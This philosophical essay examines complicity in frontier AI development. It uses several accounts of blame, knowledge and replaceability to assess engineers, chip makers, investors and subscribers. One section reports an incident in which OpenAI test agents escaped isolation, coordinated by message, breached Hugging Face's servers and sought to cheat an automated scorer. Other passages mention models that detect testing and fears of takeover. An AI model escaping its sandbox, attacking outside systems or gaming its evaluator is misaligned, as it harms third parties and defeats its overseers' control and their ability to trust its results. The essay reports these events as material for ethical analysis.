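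Proximity is how close an act is to the wrong in the chain of causes. A person bears less responsibility when more decisions and accidents lie between the two, because the act is less certain to lead to the wrong. By this measure, a company that makes lithography machines is far from a training run. Whether an act can be reversed can matter more than its distance, because an early act may lock in everything that follows. A chip designer that has completed a sale of accelerators may therefore bear more responsibility than a cloud company that rents them out, which it can stop doing, even though the designer is further from the training run.

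In their précis, Lepora and Goodin also mention how often someone contributes. An engineer contributes every working day and a subscriber every month, while someone who gives a laboratory one afternoon of legal advice contributes once. Help that comes after a wrong can also count if the wrong is part of a continuing practice. A prominent scientist who excuses a laboratory for releasing a model without proper tests cannot affect that release, but he may make the next one easier.

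The planning role component distinguishes making a plan from carrying out someone else's. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps to devise a plan for a nuclear bomb with another who does a technical job on it purely for pay. Both are complicit, though their roles are very different. A related component, responsiveness, measures how far a person adjusts her work to keep the plan on course, rather than doing exactly what she is told. The book treats both components as parts of a person's attitude to the wrong, but the arithmetical version counts them as contribution. An engineer who has adopted the laboratory's plan as his own may therefore score twice for the same commitment, once under contribution and once under shared purpose.

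Some people think a contribution does not shrink when the wrongdoer has alternatives. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, an article on services for drug users, describes Mellema's distinction between enabling a harm, which means supplying a key ingredient, and facilitating it, which means making it more likely. In the article's example, a woman who sells a murderer his gun enables the murder even if he could have bought another gun or used a kitchen knife. By this standard, the chip designer's role stays the same when a rival brings out an equally good chip, although its centrality would fall.

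### The engineer and the saver

The formula is easiest to assess with numbers. The ones used here are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the wrong is exposing people to an unjustified risk of catastrophe, and set its badness at 1. The engineer who trains models works voluntarily and knows what he is building, but he is unsure whether it is wrong, so his responsibility is 0.8. He is one of hundreds of staff, so his contribution is 0.1. The saver has never looked at what her index fund holds, though perhaps she should have, so her responsibility is 0.2. Her contribution is 0.001, which is probably too high.

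The definition of "purpose" can change the scores greatly, even when everyone's conduct stays the same. If "purpose" means causing the harm, neither the engineer nor the saver shares it, and nor does anybody at the laboratory. The engineer then scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.1, or 0.08, and the saver scores 0.0002. If "purpose" means building the model, the engineer shares it almost completely, say 0.9, and the saver, who wants the companies in her fund to prosper, might share it at 0.1. The engineer's score rises to 0.08 + (0.8 × 0.9), or 0.80, which is ten times as high, and the saver's rises to 0.0202, about a hundred times as high.

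Lepora and Goodin write of sharing the wrongdoer's *wrongful* purposes, so wanting to build a model should not by itself count against the engineer. But if only a wish to cause harm counted, shared purpose would be irrelevant to every reckless enterprise, which also seems wrong. The most sensible reading is that if the laboratory's wrong is going ahead despite an unjustified risk, the relevant purpose is going ahead regardless of that risk. An engineer who presses for release before the safety tests are finished shares that purpose, while one who wants the model built but would gladly wait for the tests mostly does not. With a shared purpose of 0.3, the engineer would score 0.32.

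The arithmetic also depends on the plus sign. Simply multiplying all four factors would not work, because anyone who did not share the purpose would then score zero, and knowing contribution would no longer be enough. But shared purpose could instead increase blame in proportion to what a person contributed. One way to write this is responsibility × badness × contribution × (1 + shared purpose), which would at most double the score. The results are very different:

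| | Purpose means causing the harm | Purpose means building the model, added | Purpose means building the model, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.152 |
| Saver | 0.0002 | 0.0202 | 0.00022 |

Adding a term for shared purpose gives odd results for people who contribute little. A subscriber who pays 20 dollars a month and badly wants the laboratory to succeed, with the same responsibility and shared purpose as the engineer who trains the models, would score at least 0.72, nearly as much as he does. The added term also leaves out how bad the wrong is, so eager helpers in a shoplifting and in a massacre would receive the same addition. One could defend adding the term on the plausible ground that it is bad to want a wrong to succeed, however little one does about it, but it is surely worse to want a massacre than a theft. Adding also requires a common unit, and *Lepora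 and Goodin on Complicity* gives contribution a maximum of 1 but leaves the maximum for shared purpose unspecified. Anyone who uses the formula must therefore choose how much a person's attitude weighs relative to her conduct.

The difficulty may arise because a single score cannot represent both the scope of a person's blame, meaning what she is to blame for, and its degree. Collins and de Haan draw this distinction in their work on group harms, *Interconnected Blameworthiness*. They argue that shared intentions, mutual influence and common knowledge all widen the scope, so that a member of a close-knit group can be to blame for what the other members contribute. On this view, an engineer who shares his team's purpose may be to blame for more of what the team does than a colleague who works only for the salary, without being a worse person.

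These faults come from the arithmetic more than from the four factors. The formula, a "decision heuristic" according to the book's abstract, works better as a list of things to consider than as a calculation. The saver's score is tiny on most versions because she knows little and contributes almost nothing, which is clear without any multiplication.

### Complicity for a greater good

Lepora and Goodin call the blame that their formula measures *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against an act but may not settle whether the act is right. When someone contributes to a wrong for the sake of a greater good, they think it is better for her to admit the wrong than to deny it on the grounds that her intentions are pure. The admission can also affect what she does next. If an engineer stays at a laboratory to improve its safety and accepts that he is adding to a danger meanwhile, he has more reason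 to keep checking whether his presence still achieves anything than if he thought himself innocent.

Gardner thinks we must settle at least some questions of justification before deciding who is an accomplice, so a fully justified contributor might not be an accomplice at all. Mellema reaches a similar result by holding that an accomplice is always blameworthy. Gardner and Mellema could agree with Lepora and Goodin that the engineer should stay, but disagree with them about whether staying leaves him with anything to regret or make up for.

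Published responses to the book have mostly concerned its hard cases. Calain (2017) praises its precision but remarks that readers new to humanitarian ethics may find it disconcerting to see aid work illustrate a theory of complicity. Safety researchers at AI laboratories would probably feel the same if their own work were the example. Shue (2017), in *Complicity and torture*, accepts that it can be right to contribute to a wrong whose purpose one does not share. He questions the book's treatment of doctors whose care for tortured prisoners may help the torture continue. Lepora and Goodin say the doctor should respect the prisoner's wishes, but Shue objects that some torture aims to reduce its victims to an infantile state, in which they may no longer be able to decide.

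Lepora and Goodin accept the point about capacity but not the conclusion that the doctor should refuse. They reply that refusal would abandon the victim and might reinforce the torturers' message that he is no better than a child, which would itself be a form of complicity. The usual substitutes for consent are of little use either, since the doctor cannot ask the family or be sure what is best for the patient. An engineer who stays for the sake of safety cannot use this defence, because it depends on a particular patient asking for help, and the people an AI model might endanger have not asked the engineer to stay.

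### The Catholic doctrine of cooperation

Catholic theologians have been grading complicity, which they call cooperation in evil, for more than three centuries. Flannery's *Avoiding illicit connection with evil* recounts that in 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion that a servant who helped his master climb through a window to violate a virgin did not sin mortally if the servant acted for fear of ill treatment or dismissal. In the following century Alphonsus Liguori, whom theologians still cite on the subject, distinguished formal from material cooperation.

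Keenan and Kopfensteiner (1995), in *The Principle of Cooperation*, explain the doctrine as the American bishops apply it to Catholic hospitals. Cooperation is formal if the cooperator intends the wrong, and is then always wrong. It is material if she helps without intending the wrong. Material cooperation is immediate if she does the same thing as the wrongdoer, and only duress can excuse this, though not always. It is mediate if her act remains distinct from the wrongdoer's, and it can then be permissible if she has a proportionately grave reason. Liguori held that a graver wrong requires a weightier reason, and that proximate (close) help requires a weightier reason than remote help. Cooperators must also avoid scandal, which here means leading others to think the wrong is acceptable.

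A person's cooperation can be formal even if she denies intending the wrong. It is implicitly formal if nothing except that intention could explain her conduct. Keenan and Kopfensteiner give the example of a judge who takes only divorce cases.

Applying these categories is harder than defining them. Keenan and Kopfensteiner regard a servant's carrying of his master's love letters as harmless in itself and distinct from the master's adultery. Liguori held that carrying such letters was never permissible, because it encouraged the master's desire. Keenan and Kopfensteiner also cite an earlier Jesuit, Gerald Kelly, who classed nurses at an immoral operation as material cooperators because they do exactly the same work at a moral one. Flannery classes a reluctant medical student who hands a surgeon the instruments for an abortion as a formal cooperator. The student does not share the surgeon's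 intention, but that intention gives everything he does in the room its meaning.

The engineer's position depends on this dispute. He could say, like Kelly's nurses, that he would write the same code for a perfectly safe model. Flannery would presumably answer that the code makes sense only as part of the model the engineer is helping to build. Even if his cooperation is material, it looks immediate, since training the model is what the laboratory does. Only duress could then excuse him, and an engineer who could easily find another job is not under duress. So if training the model is wrong, the doctrine is stricter with him than Lepora and Goodin, who would let a sufficiently great good outweigh any degree of complicity. Under the doctrine, no good outcome can make formal cooperation permissible.

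The doctrine of cooperation is more lenient with people further away. Selling chips is a different act from training a model, so the chip designer's cooperation is mediate, and the dispute would be over whether its reasons are grave enough. A subscriber who wants help with her letters cooperates remotely, and a modest reason may be sufficient. Material cooperation with a proportionate reason is permissible and leaves no wrong behind, whereas Lepora and Goodin hold that some wrong remains. But intention can change the category even when the act stays the same. Flannery compares two receptionists who keep visitors out of an operating theatre. One does so during every operation without thinking about what is happening inside, and the other does so because he wants the abortion to go ahead. Only the second man's cooperation is formal. Similarly, a subscriber who paid because she wanted a reckless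 laboratory to win the race would be in a worse position than one who wanted help with her letters, although both pay 20 dollars.

The bishops' directives concern hospitals, so they apply to chip makers or index funds only by analogy. Keenan and Kopfensteiner say that before a Catholic hospital enters a partnership, it should look for every realistic way to distance itself from its partner's wrongdoing and write these into the contract. This advice carries over quite well, since a cloud company could do the same with an AI laboratory. Flannery points out a gap in the doctrine. Its traditional cases involve one servant and one master, and theologians rarely mention the person these two injure. He prefers Thomas Aquinas's approach, which gives more weight to the injustice done to the victim and to how the wrongdoers might compensate her.

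For the five cases, the three accounts make different questions important:

| | Gardner | *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* | Keenan and Kopfensteiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Did its chips affect what the laboratory did? | How many likely routes to the model need its chips? | Does it have a grave enough reason to sell? |
| Cloud company | Does it act only through the laboratory's decisions? | Did it help to plan the training, and can it still withdraw? | Is renting out computers still distinct from the training? |
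| Engineer | Did the laboratory use his work, and why does he stay? | How central is he, and does he want to go ahead regardless? | Does he intend the wrong, and is he under duress? |
| Saver | Does her money reach the laboratory at all? | Should she have known what her fund holds? | Is so remote a link justified by her need to save? |
| Subscriber | Does her fee affect what the laboratory does? | What does she know, and how often does she pay? | Does she only want help with her letters? |

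## Can anyone be complicit in a danger that experts dispute?

Complicity requires a wrong, and most theories also require that the contributor knew or should have known about it. Both conditions are in doubt when experts disagree about whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. An engineer who trains models may only be helping to make an overhyped product if the sceptics are right, and even if they are mistaken, he may say that he had no way of knowing.

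### Risk without consent

Most people would say that a drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the pedestrians he passed, because he had no right to gamble with their lives. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made much the same complaint when he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives", according to the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

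The drunk driver seems to have wronged the pedestrian he nearly hit, even if she never noticed, because she would be entitled to an apology if she found out. One could object that a risk that never turns into harm leaves nobody worse off, so perhaps he only revealed a vicious character. On that view, a friend who gave him the keys would hardly be complicit, since people can help with an act but hardly with a character, and contributors to a laboratory would be complicit in nothing until somebody got hurt.

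Everybody imposes some risks on strangers. A careful driver exposes each pedestrian he passes to a tiny chance of death without asking them. If that were wrong, nobody could rightly drive, so a lack of consent is not enough to make imposing a risk wrong. It also matters how likely and how grave the harm is, whether the people at risk share the benefits, what precautions the driver takes, and whether the pedestrians had a say in the rules of the road. Careful driving does well on all of these. If the pessimists are right, training a frontier model does badly on gravity and consent, because it would put everyone alive at risk and hardly any of them have had a say.

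The case that developing AI is not wrong starts with its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay would therefore also have victims who never agreed to it, just as a catastrophe would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the comparison of AI to a dice roll with fixed odds. He argues that the danger depends on how developers train and test their models and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

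A defender can reasonably add that training a frontier model is lawful. Nobody could ask millions of people separately whether they accept the dangers of roads and power stations, so legislatures decide for them. But a legislature that has barely considered a danger has not really accepted it for anyone. Oil companies lawfully sold leaded petrol for decades while it poisoned children.

Müller and Spielkamp prefer ethical approaches in which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. Cures for some people would then not justify a serious threat to the lives of others. But even a strict theory of rights must permit ambulances to speed, which puts others at some risk, so it needs a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. If Amodei is right about how small the risks of AI could be, the risk from careful development might fall below that threshold.

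However, his defence covers only careful development. He calls building AI too fast "reckless", and by September 2026 he had concluded that the industry must slow down. So he and Coxon seem to agree that a laboratory could wrong everyone by racing ahead, though they presumably disagree about whether Anthropic is doing so. If a chip designer sells to both careful and careless laboratories, its complicity could then vary by customer.

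### The breach of Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Most were looking for information about the automated scorer so that they could cheat it more effectively.

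Hugging Face had not agreed to any of this, so it was a victim, although the harm was modest. Amodei notes that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Whether OpenAI did wrong depends on what its staff could have prevented. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

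OpenAI's part in the year's hacks looks like fairly ordinary negligence. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on AI politics, Alberto mentions two readings of the hacks, an uncontrollable technology and industry-wide negligence, and says that the choice between them is irrelevant to his point. But the choice affects who is complicit. If OpenAI was merely negligent, the wrong lay in how it ran the tests. The engineer who set up the tests is close to that wrong, but the designer of the chips that ran the agents is not, because careful tests would have used the same chips. If nobody can control such agents, the wrong lies in building them, and the chip designer is much more involved.

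People who studied the same events drew very different conclusions about the risk of catastrophe. Cotra thinks the breach "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot". But Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

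Carreira's observation is less reassuring than it sounds, because the feared catastrophe does not require malice either. The test conditions are a better reason for calm. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards and given them 898 problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed in their messages. When OpenAI later repeated such tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

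The breach therefore shows that agents can stray outside their assigned tasks and that a leading laboratory cannot be relied on to contain them. It does not show how likely a catastrophe is. Cotra's "50%" measures how far AI has progressed towards a takeover, not the probability of one, and the remaining progress may be much harder. Nor does harm to one company show that a developer would fail to prevent a larger harm, especially after such a public failure. This uncertainty does not affect whether anyone was complicit in the breach itself, because that harm has already happened.

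### What a contributor must be aware of

Philosophers call the requirement of awareness the epistemic condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of to be blameworthy: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and her alternatives. In its main example, John presses a button on a gym wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she breaks her arm. If he thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. A saver who has never looked at what her index fund holds is in the same position, because she doesn't know what her money supports. An AI engineer, by contrast, knows what her work does and is unsure only whether it will hurt anyone.

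Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be blamed for it. Some think John must have realised that Mary might break her arm, while others think it enough that he realised someone might get hurt. On the stricter view, hardly any contributor could be to blame for the breach of Hugging Face, since few people would have predicted that victim or that kind of attack. On the looser view, a contributor need only have expected that a laboratory's agents might damage somebody's systems. The looser view is more plausible here, since a man who drops bricks off a roof should not escape blame because he didn't know whom they would hit.

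The phrase "knowledge condition" is slightly misleading, because many philosophers think that a person can be to blame without knowledge in the full sense. In an example from Gideon Rosen, Dorfman kills his wife by putting arsenic in her tea. He bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, so his belief that it was poison was unjustified and did not strictly count as knowledge. Nobody would excuse him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, it is similarly plausible that a lack of knowledge does not excuse someone who believes that her act is wrong. So an engineer who believes that his laboratory is recklessly endangering people cannot excuse himself by pointing out that experts disagree. Their disagreement can excuse only people who are unsure or who think that the danger is negligible.

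Actual knowledge is still possible. Nobody can know today that a catastrophe will happen, but an engineer can know that his laboratory has skipped a test it promised to run and that people may suffer as a result.

Recklessness fits a disputed danger better. A reckless person is aware of a serious chance that she is contributing to harm and goes ahead without a good enough reason. An engineer who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and stays in the job for the salary is a clear example of recklessness, even if he thinks a good outcome is far more likely.

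Someone could and should have known of a danger if she was unaware of it but a reasonable person in her position would have known. This might be true of a cloud company's risk officer who never read the warnings that the company's largest customer published about its own models. The standard is more demanding for her than for a subscriber, whose job does not include reading such warnings.

Wilful blindness starts with a suspicion. Suppose the risk officer has heard rumours about the tenant and tells her staff not to send her its safety reports, so that she can later say she never saw them. One reason to reject the view that only a person's thoughts at the time of acting can make her blameworthy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that anyone could then escape blame by refusing to think. An older term for chosen ignorance is "affected" ignorance. According to the Encyclopedia's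 *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Michele Moody-Adams holds that moral ignorance is usually affected, even among slaveholders in ancient societies, while other philosophers think a person's culture can make moral ignorance blameless.

Perhaps the saver should have looked, but she is not wilfully blind, because she has never suspected anything. Some people avoid the facts out of fear, which seems more forgivable than avoiding them in order to plead ignorance later. But a frightened risk officer who keeps renting out the data centre has still decided that other people should bear the risk of her not knowing. Courts have their own versions of these tests, and their judgments don't always match a moral philosopher's.

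### Rosen and Zimmerman on ignorance

Rosen and Michael Zimmerman think that ignorance excuses far more often than most people suppose. Their argument can apply to an engineer who sincerely but mistakenly believes that his work is harmless.

1. He acts from ignorance, so he is to blame for his work only if he is to blame for his ignorance.
2. Nobody can simply choose what to believe. If he is to blame for his ignorance, it must be because of something he did earlier, such as skipping a colleague's talk about the danger.
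3. He is to blame for skipping the talk only if he realised at the time that skipping it was wrong. If he honestly thought it would be a waste of an afternoon, the search must go back to whatever made him think so.
4. The search can end only with an act that he knew to be wrong when he did it.

Philosophers call such an act clear-eyed akrasia, meaning that the person knowingly acts against his own better judgement. People's memories and motives are so obscure that it is hard to be sure anyone has ever done this. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate*, reports that Rosen draws the stronger conclusion that we never know that anyone is blameworthy for anything.

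This conclusion would excuse nearly everyone in the AI supply chain, but only from blame. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, separates whether an act was wrong from whether the person was blameworthy for it. The engineer's work could still be wrong, and he would have to stop once he found out that it was. The argument would equally excuse an arms dealer who had persuaded himself that his customers were peaceful, which most people will take as a sign that one of its steps is false.

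The third step is the natural one to reject. FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, holds that people can be to blame for their ignorance without ever having knowingly done wrong. Someone may fail to inquire because he is arrogant or lazy, although he had the ability and plenty of opportunity to find out. If the engineer skipped the talk because he thinks that people who worry are stupid, FitzPatrick could blame him for his arrogance, even though the engineer saw nothing wrong with it. Rosen would presumably ask how the engineer was supposed to notice a vice that he could not see in himself. That is a fair question, but it seems to imply that people are excused for their arrogance if it keeps them from noticing it.

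*Culpable Ignorance and Causal Deviance* (2025) rejects the first step instead, arguing that blame for acting in ignorance need not derive from blame for the ignorance itself. It may be enough that the person could foresee the later wrong when he did the earlier act. For example, a manager might abolish safety reviews, knowing that somebody will eventually approve a dangerous release as a result. If he then unknowingly approves one himself, on this view he is to blame because he could foresee it when he abolished the reviews.

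A different reply distinguishes ignorance of facts from ignorance of morality. Elizabeth Harman and some other philosophers hold that a person can be blameworthy without realising that her act is wrong, as long as she is aware of the features that make it wrong. Suppose two engineers stay at a laboratory. One thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. The other accepts that it is 10 per cent but thinks that cures for disease justify exposing everyone to that risk. If both are mistaken, the first is wrong about a fact and may have an excuse. The second is wrong about how much danger one may impose on others, and on Harman's view he has no excuse.

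On this view, expert disagreement about the likelihood of a catastrophe may excuse a contributor, but disagreement about how much risk is acceptable does not. The two are easily confused in practice, because "the risk is low" can mean either that a catastrophe is very unlikely or that the speaker considers the risk acceptable.

### Guerrero's case for caution

Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, argues that a person who acts from ignorance can be to blame even if her ignorance is not blameworthy. He points out that a person can be ignorant because she has never thought about a question, has reached the wrong answer, or has thought about it and does not know what to believe. Only the undecided person takes a chance when she acts. For example, a hunter who cannot tell in thick fog whether a shape is a deer or a man can still choose not to fire at it.

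The title of Guerrero's paper, "Don't Know, Don't Kill", sums up his principle. He suggests that it supports an argument against killing and eating certain animals, since a person who does not know whether an animal's death matters morally should not risk finding out too late. The saver who has never thought about AI is ignorant but is not taking a chance in this sense. An engineer who has read both sides and cannot decide is taking one, because even if his doubt is blameless, he continues to expose other people to harm if the danger is real.

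Rosen could reply that the hunter knows everything that matters, because he knows that firing at unidentified shapes is wrong. If so, the hunter would not be a counterexample to Rosen's view. But the undecided engineer probably knows something similar, so Rosen might have to blame him too. The engineer could avoid blame only if he sincerely believed that taking the chance was permissible.

A better objection is that caution may do harm. The hunter who holds his fire loses only a dinner, but if Amodei is right about diseases, holding AI back will lead to deaths, and "don't know, don't kill" is no guide to which deaths to risk. A contributor who uses this defence has to apply it consistently, though. If a subscriber's 20 dollars a month are too little to hasten a catastrophe, they are also too little to hasten a cure. In any case, the help she gets with letters is closer to the hunter's dinner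 than to a medical necessity.

The principle also needs some limit on which doubts count. Nobody can rule out that a new particle accelerator, or even a new household appliance, will cause a disaster. If the mere possibility were enough, nobody could do anything. The doubts about AI must have some basis in evidence, and experts disagree about whether they do.

### Averaging the experts

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10 per cent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that, in general, the more senior employees of AI developers are, the more concerned they are. Newport, who quotes both men, calls this way of talking "deranged". He thinks agents built on language models have more uneven and limited abilities than company announcements suggest, so he does not believe that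 they can become superintelligent by themselves or threaten humanity's existence.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will soon speed up its own development. Amodei thinks this began around the summer of 2026 and could outpace people's ability to control the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more guarded and says that AI systems able to design their own successors are "not inevitable".

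The broader reviews of the evidence do not settle the dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published five months before the breach, describes growing experimental evidence of deception, including models that can tell when someone is testing them. But it finds too little evidence to determine reliably whether such abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) deliberately does not estimate how likely a loss of control is.

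Some people treat this disagreement as if it made the danger negligible. Suppose that a contributor finds two groups of experts equally credible, and that one puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent. If she gives them equal weight, her estimate is:

(0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 0.1%) = 5.05%

The result is about fifty times the sceptics' figure and about half the pessimists'. She would have to give the sceptics about 91 per cent of the weight to bring it below 1 per cent. Other methods of averaging favour the sceptics more. The geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is 1 per cent. But few people would board an aircraft with a 1 per cent chance of crashing, and fewer would expose somebody else's children to that risk.

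Müller and Spielkamp would object that these figures have no proper basis. We can estimate the probability that a coin lands heads by tossing it many times, but nobody has observed many civilisations building advanced AI. Researchers who are surveyed about the probability of unprecedented events can therefore give only personal judgements, and putting those judgements into a formula gives them a "false precision". On this view, averaging two guesses only produces another guess.

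Critics are right that averaging estimates of 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent to get 5.05 per cent gives false precision and creates no evidence. If averaging did create evidence, anyone could invent a disaster, declare it 10 per cent likely, and oblige everyone else to take it seriously. But the sceptics' 0.1 per cent is also a guess, and being unable to measure the danger doesn't show that it is small.

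The warnings therefore need some other support. The breach provides a little, and so does the fact that people like Hubinger work with models that outsiders have not seen. But these insiders may also have reasons to exaggerate. Müller and Spielkamp think that talk of distant catastrophe is convenient for AI companies because it does not threaten their profits. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's essay was a marketing ploy ahead of a share sale, though he chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei about the need to "pace the frontier", but the two are rivals with similar interests, so they are not independent witnesses. Coxon is a more independent witness because he had left the company he was criticising.

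To be reckless, a contributor must be aware of a serious possibility of harm that she has no good reason to dismiss, but she needn't know its exact probability. On the evidence of 2026, it is hard to see how someone who has followed the dispute closely could lack that awareness, unless she has examined the technical arguments and found a specific mistake in the pessimists' case.

### Deferring to the sceptics

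Most laypeople cannot examine the technical arguments and have to rely on someone else. Guerrero describes a president who consults a varied panel of scientists, lawyers, economists and moral experts before deciding whether to sign a law. She thinks hard about their advice and signs. The law does more harm than good, for reasons none of them could have anticipated, and she is blameless. Guerrero contrasts her with a dogsitter who has read Descartes and believes that dogs feel no pain. The dogsitter repeatedly rolls a heavy wheelbarrow over a dog's tail to avoid a slightly longer walk. He has never bothered to pick up the magazines on his coffee table that explain in detail that dogs do feel pain.

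The dogsitter also defers to an expert, and a famous one, but he is to blame because he picked the expert who suited him and ignored everything else he could have consulted. A subscriber who reads one confident sceptic and stops there because she wants to keep her chatbot does much the same. If she has read several people on different sides and finds the sceptics more convincing, she is more like the president. Guerrero suggests that the duty to investigate may be heavier when the act is more serious. On that basis, an evening's reading might be enough for the subscriber, while a chip designer that earns billions from laboratories could afford a panel like the president's.

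Deferring to the sceptics about extinction gives the subscriber no reason to think that the laboratory she pays is harmless. Newport doubts that AI agents will end the world, but he expects unrestricted ones to do a great deal of harm, and he calls a proposed boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products "a good start". Müller and Spielkamp think that regulating existing models is already urgent.

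An engineer inside a laboratory has less reason to defer to anyone outside it. In late May 2026, a team inside OpenAI knew that the company's agents were leaving each other messages, but outsiders did not. If a member of that team had dismissed this because a well-known professor thinks such fears are exaggerated, he would have been trusting someone who had seen less than he had.

An engineer at an AI company doesn't have to agree with his most worried colleagues. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are presumably more likely to apply for jobs at these companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An engineer who has studied the incident reports and still thinks the danger is small is exercising his own judgement, and if he is wrong, he may be blameless. People inside a laboratory also don't all see the same evidence. The leaders who dealt with the July incident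 at OpenAI did not understand what another team had already noticed, and an accountant there might have learned of it from the newspapers. But an engineer can ask to see what his colleagues have found, which a subscriber cannot do. If he never asks because he suspects the answer would trouble him, he is wilfully blind, whichever experts turn out to be right.

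## Does it matter that someone else would have done it?

An engineer who accepts that his laboratory is being reckless may still see no point in leaving, because the laboratory would hire someone else. Replaceability is the extent to which another party would make the same contribution if the first withdrew. The engineer's case differs somewhat from that of the Dresden airman, whose bombs fell alongside thousands of others, because the engineer's replacement will do the work only if the engineer doesn't.

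Williams (1973), in *A critique of utilitarianism*, gives the best-known example. George has just qualified as a chemist and cannot find a job. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research into chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept because he is against chemical warfare. The older man is not keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on if George refuses, and that the post will certainly go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and would probably push the research on with more zeal.

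If George refuses, his family stays poor and the weapons may arrive sooner, so refusing seems worse for everybody. A safety-minded engineer could likewise argue that if she turned down a job at an AI laboratory, it would go to somebody who never thinks about safety. Williams expects a utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, to tell George to take the job. He thinks utilitarians cannot make sense of integrity, because it matters to George what part he plays in the research, and not only how much research gets done.

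Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, is more sympathetic to the utilitarian. He discusses a scientist who agrees that his country would do better not to research chemical and biological weapons, but who says, correctly, that someone else will do the research if he doesn't. Others used the same argument to defend British arms sales to South Africa. Glover remarks that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer, and that few of us would take the argument seriously from them. But he thinks that anyone who believes consequences are what matter will find it very hard to refute.

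Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover thinks the usual retort, "What if everybody did the same?", fails. The scientist is proposing only that a qualified scientist may accept a chemical weapons job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise take it. If everybody followed that rule, there would be no more weapons than before. Leaving the other candidates out of the description can give a different answer, but it ignores facts that affect the outcome. Similarly, a country that disarmed without considering how its rivals would react might be destroyed.

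### How good is the replacement?

"Someone else will do it" usually means that someone else will probably do it, about as well, after a while. Suppose that an engineer refuses a post at a laboratory. There is a 90 per cent chance that the laboratory fills it, and the person it finds would be 95 per cent as productive as she would have been. The laboratory loses all of her contribution if it finds nobody and 5 per cent of it otherwise, so its expected loss is:

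0.1 + (0.9 × 0.05) = 0.145

When she refuses, the laboratory loses 14.5 per cent of what she would have contributed. If she is exceptionally good, that could still be more than an average colleague's whole contribution. A delay in replacing her adds to the loss. If she would have stayed for three years and the laboratory takes three months to find a replacement, the loss rises to about 22 per cent.

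The result depends heavily on how good the replacement is. If the next candidate is only half as productive, the expected loss is 55 per cent, before counting any delay. For the laboratory to expect no loss from her refusal, the replacement would have to be about 11 per cent more productive than she is, to make up for the chance that nobody takes the post.

George's older friend could fairly object that productivity is the wrong thing to measure, because a careless replacement might do less work and still create more danger. If each unit of the replacement's work carries 20 per cent more risk than the engineer's, the expected risk from the post if she refuses it is 0.9 × 0.95 × 1.2, or 1.026, times what it would have been with her in it. Her refusal would have raised the expected risk by 2.6 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that the defence can succeed even when the replacement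 is only somewhat more careless. However, the engineer has to compare her own care with that of a stranger, and a large salary depends on her answer.

Some effects of refusing a job remain even when someone else takes it. Glover's scientist could do useful research instead, whereas the other candidates may not care whether their work is useful. If he refuses on principle, he may make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Anthropic can presumably replace Jacob Coxon, but hiring a new engineer will not undo the publicity Coxon's resignation attracted.

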